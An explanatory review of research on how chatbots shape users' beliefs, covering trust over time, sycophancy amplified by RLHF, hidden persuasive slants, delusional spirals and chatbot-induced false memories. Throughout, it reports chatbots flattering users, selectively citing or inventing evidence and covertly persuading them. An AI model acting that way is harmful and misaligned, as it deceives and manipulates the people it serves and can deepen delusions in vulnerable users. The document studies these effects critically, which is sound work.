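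### Does trust grow with use?

If people trust a chatbot more each day, they may scrutinize a claim it makes in the fourth week less than they would have in the first. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind, measured the early part of this process. Participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had no personal information.

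People rated the chatbot as slightly more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, with each session. These ratings rose by about 0.15 points each time, whether or not the chatbot was personalised. People also became more willing to take its advice. At first, they were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the ordinary one, perhaps because they found it intrusive for a new chatbot to act as if it knew them.

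The experiment measured trust and readiness to take advice, not whether anyone's beliefs about an issue changed. It also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, the analysis covers only 992 who stayed to the end, so the rise in trust may not apply to people who disliked the chatbot enough to leave.

The evidence that trust grows over longer periods is mixed. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, ratings of how helpful the chatbots were stayed about the same, and people felt less understood as the weeks passed. People also got used to the warmer versions, which they found 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet they became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warmer versions. People may therefore keep returning to a chatbot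 they enjoy less, which would give it more chances to influence them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) examined this kind of attachment in 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The study measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, but not beliefs, and had no comparison group without a chatbot. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how long to talk, so their loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

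Some evidence suggests that people who trust language models are more easily influenced by them. In Talk2AI, trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much people said their opinion had changed. People also reported more change if they were more agreeable, more extraverted or more inclined to enjoy difficult thinking. Those who enjoy difficult thinking may have been more interested in the chatbot's arguments and more willing to reconsider, although one might have expected them to examine the arguments more critically.

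In one statistical model, everything the researchers had measured about the people and their conversations explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Allowing each person to have their own typical level of change raised this to 55%. Some people consistently reported more change than others, for reasons the questionnaires did not measure.

The paper's title says that models can persuade *only* susceptible people, which goes further than these results. People who trust chatbots may just be more willing to say that one has influenced them, and other people may still be influenced, though less. Two experiments that randomly assigned the chatbot's behaviour also found less evidence of a susceptible group. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the main effects of sycophancy were no stronger in people who were more agreeable or who already trusted AI advice. In the eight-week experiment,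 the persuasive chatbot moved people who trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Repeated persuasion can also put people off. Users in the eight-week experiment trusted and used the persuasive version no less than the unmodified one, but they were slightly more likely to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it afterwards. A company that slanted its chatbot more heavily might lose users before the slant had much effect, if they noticed it and had an alternative.

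### Learning from the chatbot or depending on it

A user who often asks a chatbot whether news stories are true might learn to spot false ones, or might stop trying. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then judged new ones alone. The researchers had first removed the items that the model got wrong, so its advice was reliable.

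Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to new items. By week 4, accuracy on the unaided test at the end of each session had fallen 15.3 points from the start of the study, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

People also judged items alone at the start of each session, before they had talked to the chatbot that day. Their accuracy on that test was 6.8 points lower in week 4, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had lost a skill, they should have done clearly worse on both tests. The drop on the other test may therefore reflect tiredness, or a brief habit of leaving the work to the chatbot, rather than the growing dependence it resembles. Rani and colleagues allow for both explanations.

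The study was also small. Of the 105 people who began it, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67. It had no comparison group that judged the news for four weeks without a chatbot, so people might have become less careful even without one. The results are reasonable evidence that the conversations taught people little, but only weak evidence of lasting damage.

About a quarter of participants were sceptical at first but believed by the end that the chatbot was teaching them to recognise false information, although the group as a whole had not improved. Someone who wrongly believes they have learned to spot false information may be less likely to check the next claim they see.

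### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

One openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of occasional remarks did, on the same questions and with people from the same sample. The researchers also treated one question as an imaginary vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The single conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, and the eight weeks of remarks shifted it by about 1.

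Convictions in Talk2AI may have stayed stable because the models weren't instructed to persuade, because people had probably already heard a good deal about climate change and health misinformation, or because participants rated how strongly they held their own arguments, not a claim before and after a conversation. None of these explanations accounts for the gap in the eight-week experiment. Its researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, chose a policy on which few people have firm views, and measured both effects with the same questions.

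The difference more likely comes from how people encountered the arguments. The persuasive version could bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, while the user was asking about something else. When it did, the sentences that named the policy usually totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas the effects of many of the passing remarks had weeks to fade before they were measured.

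Another experiment with the same participants supports this explanation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some of them, and it gave the others a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore noticeably shift opinions if people discuss the subject with the chatbot.

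People may return to a personal question every week, but none of these experiments gave them a chatbot that took the same side on it each time. To find out whether such shifts add up, researchers could randomly assign people to one conversation or eight, and test their beliefs again a month after the last one. The eight-week experiment was meant to include a follow-up after four weeks, but the researchers cancelled it because the first effect was so small. If shifts fade by a fifth each week and otherwise add up, eight weekly conversations should leave about four times as much change as one, at every point after the last conversation. A smaller ratio would suggest habituation or resistance, and a larger one would suggest that people had become easier to persuade.

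## When do a user and a chatbot push each other further into a belief?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers decide which side the chatbot will take. In ordinary use, users often steer it toward a side without meaning to. Someone who suspects their partner doesn't respect them might ask, "Was it disrespectful of my partner to forget our plans again?" A sycophantic chatbot replies that the hurt makes sense and that forgetting plans can show a lack of respect. Now a little surer, the user describes two more incidents without asking whether they were disrespectful. The model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, which now includes the complaints and its own agreement with them, so it becomes more likely to agree again. If the chatbot stores memories of past conversations, a later conversation may start from the same view of the partner.

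*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Mental Health*) uses the term "bidirectional belief amplification" for the process in which a user and a chatbot push each other further into a belief. In psychiatry, a *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. The feedback loop escalates only if the user's messages shift the chatbot's answers and those answers shift the user's beliefs. If either influence is weak, the conversation should stabilize.

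### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Raters' biases can affect their choices. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which answers that matched a user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people generally prefer information that supports what they already think.

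A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by

e^(*βr*)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

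Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 30% of its answers before this training. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, a common type of reward model will score it about 0.4 higher than a correction. The model will then agree 39% of the time with *β* = 1 and 76% of the time with *β* = 5. If raters instead prefer the correction 60% of the time, *β* = 5 will reduce agreement to about 5%.

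Training on approval can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the raters reward. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, rewards favoured agreement for some prompts but not all. The result also depends on how often the model agreed beforehand. A model that agrees with a false claim 1% of the time will still do so only about 7% of the time after the harder training. Sycophancy may be more likely on questions about someone's partner than on questions about arithmetic, because one answer is less clearly right.

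In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite accounts in which such lapses come from giving too much weight to short-term signs of what users like.

### How a conversation changes the chatbot

A model's answers can also shift during a conversation, without further training. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after they had discussed or read about a subject. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and about requests that a model might refuse as unsafe, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions. When models looked for their own sources online, they changed between 2% and 11% of their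 answers.

The models in these debates argued with other models, which may be more persistent and articulate than most users. The researchers also chose safety questions on which models had disagreed, and answers to such questions are probably easier to change. The experiment therefore shows that text in a conversation can shift a model's stance, but it doesn't show how far ordinary users shift it.

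*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured how far opinions shifted in both the participants, 266 Americans, and the chatbot. Each participant gave an opinion on one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some then read a statement against their view. The others debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, after the researchers had told it to argue against them. One version of the chatbot also had personal information about the participant. The table shows how far ratings moved on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

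| What participants did | Average change in the person's rating | Average change in the chatbot's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read an opposing statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated a chatbot did not change their views significantly more than people who only read a statement, but the chatbots' positions shifted a lot. In 133 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended closer together without swapping positions. The chatbot moved further in 89 of these, the person in 36, and they moved equally far in eight.

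If users keep their views and chatbots shift toward them, the two will end up agreeing on roughly what the user thought at the start, and neither will push the other further into the belief. This is a serious problem for the idea that chatbots lead users step by step into new beliefs.

The result leaves open whether the standard chatbot moves users further than the statement does. The chatbot moved people an estimated 0.12 points further, with a margin of error of about 0.34. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9 points out of 100, which would be about 0.36 points on this scale, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. The paper also gives its final sample as 259, although the three groups add up to 249.

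Part of the chatbots' movement may also have been GPT-4o returning to its usual balanced answers, which could happen in any long conversation. The researchers had assigned it an extreme position to defend, and on average it moved towards neutral without changing sides.

The study also tested only chatbots that began by disagreeing. In a spiral, the chatbot supports the user from early on, and these debates ended at about the point where that support might have begun. Participants greatly underestimated how much the gap had narrowed. A user who doesn't notice a chatbot adapting to them may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

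### What a perfectly rational user would conclude

That mistake is central to a mathematical model by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They define a delusional spiral as growing confidence in a false claim over a conversation. They describe the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Chandra and colleagues asked whether a spiral could happen even to someone who updates their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' theorem.

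In their example, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which in fact they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. Someone who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts, such as news items. Because vaccines are safe, each item has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. If they were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
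3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial answer picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic answer gives whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the answer was impartial.

The chatbot answers sycophantically with a fixed probability and impartially the rest of the time. Each item changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). A user who starts at 50% is therefore 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous after hearing 12 more items for danger than for safety.

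Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Users very rarely became 99% sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only 10% of answers were sycophantic, users became this sure significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up information at random also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors didn't depend on what the user had said.

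The table shows why the beliefs escalate. It gives the chance that the next item will point towards danger, calculated from the numbers above for a chatbot that is always sycophantic.

| User's belief that vaccines are dangerous | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic, true items only | Sycophantic, can make items up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
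| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |

An impartial chatbot's evidence doesn't depend on what the user thinks, so over time it leads nearly everyone to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives evidence that matches the user's view, though it isn't trying to convince anyone of either view. Suppose the question is whether something is dangerous, and it is in fact safe. A user who happens to lean towards "dangerous" early on says so more often, hears more evidence for it and leans further that way. Through the same process, a user who leans towards "safe" becomes confident of the truth.

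### Why true answers and warnings are not enough

Making the chatbot truthful reduces the number of spirals in the model, but a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can find a true item to support them unless both items point to safety. That happens 36% of the time, so the chatbot supports the false belief in the other 64% of such rounds.

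Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the danger, over half of what they hear will favour it, although every item is true. With these numbers, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of the danger, compared with less than 1% of users with an impartial chatbot. GPT-4o's slanted but accurate summaries of the Seattle strike influenced readers through similar selection, but their slant did not depend on the reader.

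The other remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues modelled an informed user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its answers, but not how often this one is sycophantic. This user estimates both the level of sycophancy and the safety of vaccines from the pattern of answers. If the chatbot agrees almost every time, the user soon notices and stops learning from it. Sycophancy in 10% to 50% of answers is harder to detect, because an honest chatbot would also agree often with a user who was right. At those rates, spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot.

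Combining the remedies did not remove the effect either. For informed users, a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth was more misleading than one that made things up, probably because carefully chosen facts look more like an unbiased sample. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery. He and Torres both suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling.

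The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" can mislead, because the users who spiral most often in the model reason correctly from a false assumption, that the chatbot reports facts impartially. Informed users don't make that mistake. If they start at 50%, probability theory limits their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to about one in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. The model therefore supports warning users about sycophancy more strongly than its title suggests. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small increase in risk still matters when a billion people use chatbots.

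Other assumptions also matter. The user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot and treats every item as new, independent evidence, although a real chatbot often repeats itself in different words. The user also starts undecided, and the researchers found that starting closer to the truth made spirals rarer. On the other hand, the model keeps the chatbot's sycophancy fixed, so it leaves out part of the danger if long conversations make real chatbots more agreeable.

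### Do people respond the way the model predicts?

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar theory on 557 people, using a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people think of "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence and received another example that fitted the true rule.

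When the examples were random, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When GPT-5.1 ran the game with its default behavior, 5.9% did, similar to the 8.4% who found it when the researchers told the chatbot to choose examples that fitted the participant's guess. Participants' confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale with random examples but rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot. Most participants in the default group therefore ended up slightly surer of a wrong answer, although the examples they saw were valid.

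Flattery doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% of people found the rule, which was no worse than with the default chatbot. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a chatbot may treat a guess as a request for supporting examples, or may choose examples that fit the conversation so far, so training on approval may not be the only cause. The puzzle was abstract, and nobody had a stake in the answer. Someone asking about their partner has stronger feelings about the answer, but also has many ways to check what the chatbot says.

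In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) gave people hundreds of encounters with a biased AI. Their studies had 1,401 participants in total. In the first experiment, 50 people glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, and leaning towards the more common answer helped it predict them.

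Another 50 people then did the task with this system. On each trial they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they could not copy it. They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone, but 56.3% of the time on average with the AI, and 61.4% in the final block of trials. People who saw answers from other humans did not become significantly more biased. The AI had a larger effect partly because its answers were more biased than people's, and partly because people changed their answers more often when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI.

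In another task, people judged which way dots were moving. A biased AI made their judgements more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate. The effects were equally large, but people thought the accurate AI had influenced them more. Repeated exposure to an AI can therefore teach people a bias they are barely aware of, and it can also correct their errors.

These experiments did not involve chatbots or arguments, and the AI did not adapt to the person using it. The loop in the first experiment ran from one group of people through an AI to another group, which is closer to what could happen across a whole population. Participants got no feedback on their answers and had no reason to care whether the faces looked sad, which may be why they changed their judgments so much more readily than Jiang and colleagues' participants, who were defending their own opinions.

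### Inside delusional conversations

The most direct evidence about spirals comes from people who have been through one. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. After long discussions of new discoveries in physics, one participant wrote as a prophet and tried to found a church. Others believed that their chatbot was conscious. An AI classifier found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. But all the logs came from people with delusional thinking, so they don't show how much less sycophantic chatbots are in ordinary conversations.

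In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the same team (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) then studied how users and chatbots influenced each other. An AI labelled each of 390,447 messages from 19 people's chats according to whether it endorsed a delusion. It found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did. In the team's statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. If another delusional message arrives before the influence has faded, their influences add up.

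| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Effect strengths are in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. A turn is one message from whoever is being influenced. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that disappeared almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted a little longer. The effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones was the largest overall. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has ended.

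If this is right, sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion may keep endorsing it to stay consistent with what it said before, even if the user stops pushing. Starting a new conversation should help by removing the earlier messages, unless the chatbot has stored the idea in its memory.

A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This doesn't prove that the chatbots changed what people thought. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on a supposed discovery in physics, both will produce many delusional messages because of the subject, regardless of who influences whom. The AI that labelled each message also read the three messages before it, so a delusional message could have made the next few look delusional too, which would exaggerate all four influences.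 About a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not delusional according to most of the human raters who checked them.

The chatbot's "longer-lasting" influence on users is also very brief. With a half-life of 0.81 turns, only about 3% of the effect of one message remains after four more messages from the user. Accumulated influence lasted longer, but the study measured it over messages, not days. The study shows how delusional talk continues within a conversation, but provides little evidence of how firmly anyone believed it the next day.

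Dohnány and colleagues also support the loop with 300 simulated conversations, each ten turns long, about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. This shows that two language models can behave this way when some of the chatbots are instructed to reinforce paranoia. No humans took part, and the researchers call the simulation a proof of concept.

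The article's clinical argument doesn't depend on the simulation. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence, so a few validating answers could affect them more. People with mental illness are also lonelier on average, which may lead them to talk to chatbots for longer and leave them with fewer friends to question an odd idea. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it never rejects them. Two of the researchers have seen patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use seemed to follow this pattern. These explanations are plausible and fit what psychiatrists know about delusions, but the article doesn't measure how much each factor raises the risk.

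### How common are delusional spirals?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often users and chatbots push each other further into a belief, and the available figures measure different things. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs*. Futurism notes that with 800 million weekly users, that would be around 560,000 people. But some people have psychosis or mania in any week whether or not they use a chatbot, so the estimate suggests how many people in this condition talk to ChatGPT, not how many became ill because of it. Sharma and colleagues' figures for Claude conversations have a similar limitation.

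Medical records give a much lower figure. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. Researchers searched the records for mentions of AI and read those of patients with a diagnosis of psychosis. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the study, reports that they judged chatbot use to have worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total. This is probably an undercount, because records mention chatbots only if someone brings them up, and they exclude people who never sought treatment there. The study period also began in December 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

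In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified distorted ideas the patient already had. In only three did it seem to have set off symptoms in someone who had none before. These judgements were made from written notes and can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but they suggest that spirals usually build on an existing belief.

A person can have a prior vulnerability without a known illness. Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, so many of them may have had no diagnosis when the conversations began. The share was about 18% among patients with psychosis who used chatbots only for everyday purposes, but that group had just 17 people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because someone in the early stages of psychosis may turn to a chatbot to make sense of experiences that already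 frighten them.

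## When does a planted belief become the user's own?

A user who came to distrust their partner over a month of conversations with a chatbot may lose the suspicion soon after the conversations stop, or may keep it for years and forget that a chatbot contributed to it. Guingrich and colleagues call the lasting kind of belief "integrated". Researchers could test for integration with three checks.

- Persistence: the user still holds the belief when they no longer consult the model about it.
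- Spread: the belief has changed other beliefs connected to it.
- Ownership: the user treats the belief as their own view and defends it with reasons, without citing the chatbot.

A belief can pass one test and fail another. For example, someone who asks the chatbot for reassurance every week may hold a belief for a year but would lose it within a month if they stopped asking. Guingrich and colleagues allow that a user may integrate a belief with only "attenuated ownership", so a test of full ownership is stricter than their definition.

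Nobody seems to have applied all three tests to a belief that a chatbot planted. The two-month follow-up of conspiracy believers comes closest, but the conversations in that study weakened existing beliefs rather than planting new ones. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on newspaper articles, news reports and memory, which may not fully apply to chatbots.

### Central and outlying beliefs

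Guingrich and colleagues base their idea of a cascade on the BENDING model (Beliefs, Evidence, Norms, Dynamic Information Networked Graphs) from Vlasceanu, Dyckovsky and Coman's *A Network Approach to Investigate the Dynamics of Individual and Collective Beliefs* (2024). The model represents a person's outlook as a network of beliefs, evidence and perceived norms, meaning what the person thinks others do or expect. When one belief changes, the beliefs tied to it also change, and those with stronger ties change more. A central belief has many more ties than an outlying one, so changing it can disturb much of the network.

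In the partner case, "my partner does not respect me" is probably a central belief. It might be tied to evidence (the forgotten dinner), a perceived norm ("none of my friends would put up with this") and several other beliefs. Suppose each tie has a strength between −1 and 1, and when the central belief changes, each connected belief changes by that amount multiplied by the strength of the tie. The table shows what happens if a chatbot raises the central belief by 20 points on a 100-point scale.

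| Connected belief | Strength of tie | Change |
|---|---|---|
| My partner forgets plans because they don't care | 0.6 | +12 |
| My partner would not support me if I lost my job | 0.4 | +8 |
| We should move in together | −0.5 | −10 |

Each of these changes could spread further. A user who now has doubts about moving in together may also become surer that they should renew the lease on their own flat. Suppose the chatbot had instead persuaded the user that their partner's favourite café is overpriced, and that this belief has a single tie, of strength 0.1, to the belief that the partner is careless with money. The same 20-point change would then raise the second belief by only 2 points.

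### How far changes spread in experiments

Most experiments suggest much weaker ties than the ones in this example. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two ways opinions can be connected. Under static constraint, you can predict someone's view on one issue from their view on another. Under dynamic constraint, changing one view changes the other. A cascade requires dynamic constraint, but most research has measured only static constraint.

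In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) tested dynamic constraint with real newspaper opinion pieces. Each participant read either no article or one of four that criticised government spending or regulation in transport, taxation, veterans' health care or finance. If dynamic constraint holds, someone persuaded that the government wastes money on railways might also think less of its health care. The table gives average effects in standard deviations.

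| Participants | Effect on the article's own subject | Effect on the other three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 3,001 online respondents | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| 2,181 congressional staff, journalists and other professionals | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 2,524 further online respondents | 0.25 | −0.02 |

Across all three groups, the effect on other subjects was 1.4% of the direct effect, with a margin of error from −8% to 6%, so a 20-point change in one belief would move a connected belief by 0.3 points. Coppock and Green also found no delayed spread after ten days or a month. The professionals' opinions on different subjects were more strongly correlated than other people's, but changes did not spread noticeably further between those opinions.

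Railways and veterans' hospitals have little to do with each other, so Coppock and Green also tested more closely related beliefs. In one experiment, mentioning religious convictions made people more willing to let employers refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. It did not significantly change whether they would excuse officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples. In another, a graph that made the growth of income inequality look steeper raised by about 25 percentage points the share of people who thought inequality had increased, but hardly changed whether they thought the economic system was fair.

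If changing one opinion barely affects others, it is puzzling that politically active people have such consistent opinions. Coppock and Green suggest that other people may chide them for inconsistency. If so, two opinions can be correlated in a survey even though changing one would not change the other, and a network drawn from survey correlations would link them.

Some results are more favourable to the BENDING model. *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint* (Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt, 2022) reports two experiments, each with about 3,000 people, that mapped Americans' attitudes and then changed one of them. Other attitudes changed too, and those closer to the targeted attitude in the network typically changed more. *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs* found that conflict within a person's network of beliefs about genetically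 modified food or childhood vaccines predicted later changes in those beliefs. This fits the model, but a prediction from survey data is weaker evidence that change spreads between beliefs than an experiment that changes one belief and measures the others.

Published results may also make dynamic constraint, in which a change in one belief spreads to related beliefs, look more common than it is. Keskintürk (2025) writes in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* that researchers who look for it usually find little and leave their results unpublished. For the experiment in *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, Keskintürk gave 2,414 Americans facts about income inequality and social mobility and told some of them that the two issues were linked. Participants' beliefs about the issue they read about changed a great deal, but their other beliefs did not.

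The 2024 conspiracy conversations are an apparent exception because they also lowered belief in theories they had not covered. A chatbot that shows someone why one theory fails may also teach them how to question others. If so, the conversations lowered belief in the other theories directly, without the change spreading from one belief to another.

These experiments give little evidence that planting one belief usually leads to changes in many others. Beliefs about a partner may be more tightly connected than opinions about taxes and railways, because they concern one person and the user thinks about them every day. That is plausible, but it needs a separate experiment.

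### Forgetting where an idea came from

A user can come to own a belief by forgetting who suggested it. Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is knowing that you have met something before, from source memory, which is knowing where you met it. According to the leading theory, people work out the source of a memory from clues such as sights, sounds, feelings and the effort of thinking something up, rather than from a reliable label stored with it. When these clues are weak, people rely on how familiar or fluent the idea seems.

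Forgetting the source can make a doubtful claim more persuasive. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first, articles from the trustworthy sources changed more opinions, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Similarly, a user who at first doubts a claim because it came from a chatbot may later forget the source and believe the claim.

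Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember the source of work done with a chatbot. They asked 184 people for ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. A week later, they read the sentences again, mixed with ones they had never seen, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from.

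| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Source of the idea correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

When participants had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they claimed it as their own about 60% of the time, which is worse than chance. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

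Vanity does not explain this well, because participants also credited the chatbot with about a third of their own ideas when it had worded them. In the second session they saw only the sentences, and they seem to have guessed the source of each idea from the style. If so, a user who rewrites a chatbot's complaint about their partner in their own words is especially likely to remember the complaint as their own thought.

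The participants produced 40 ideas in one sitting and had no reason to care about any of them, so they may have forgotten more than they would have about a judgment of their partner. They also didn't need to believe their ideas would work. The experiment shows how people can lose track of a chatbot's contribution, but it does not show that they become more convinced of an idea once they think it is theirs.

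### Remembering something that did not happen

In a false memory, a person mistakes a suggestion for their own experience. People who believe something because a chatbot said so can reconsider when they learn that the chatbot was wrong, but this is much harder if they think they saw it happen.

In experiments by Elizabeth Loftus and others since the 1970s, misleading questions have changed what witnesses report. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), including Loftus, applied the method to chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then asked all but a control group 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. Some participants answered on a form, some to a chatbot that only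 read out the questions, and some to a language model instructed to agree with them and elaborate. If they said there had been a camera, the model praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the car.

Everyone then answered questions about the video, that day and again a week later. The table shows the percentage of the five possible false memories that they reported.

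| What participants did | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Misleading questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Misleading questions from a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Misleading questions from a chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The agreeable chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the scripted one, so its feedback mattered as well as its questions. Chan and colleagues emphasise that these false memories were just as common a week later, but the control group's nearly doubled over that week, possibly because the memory test itself mentioned the false details. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 points to 16, and some of the false memories that the chatbot's group reported after a week would have formed without the chatbot.

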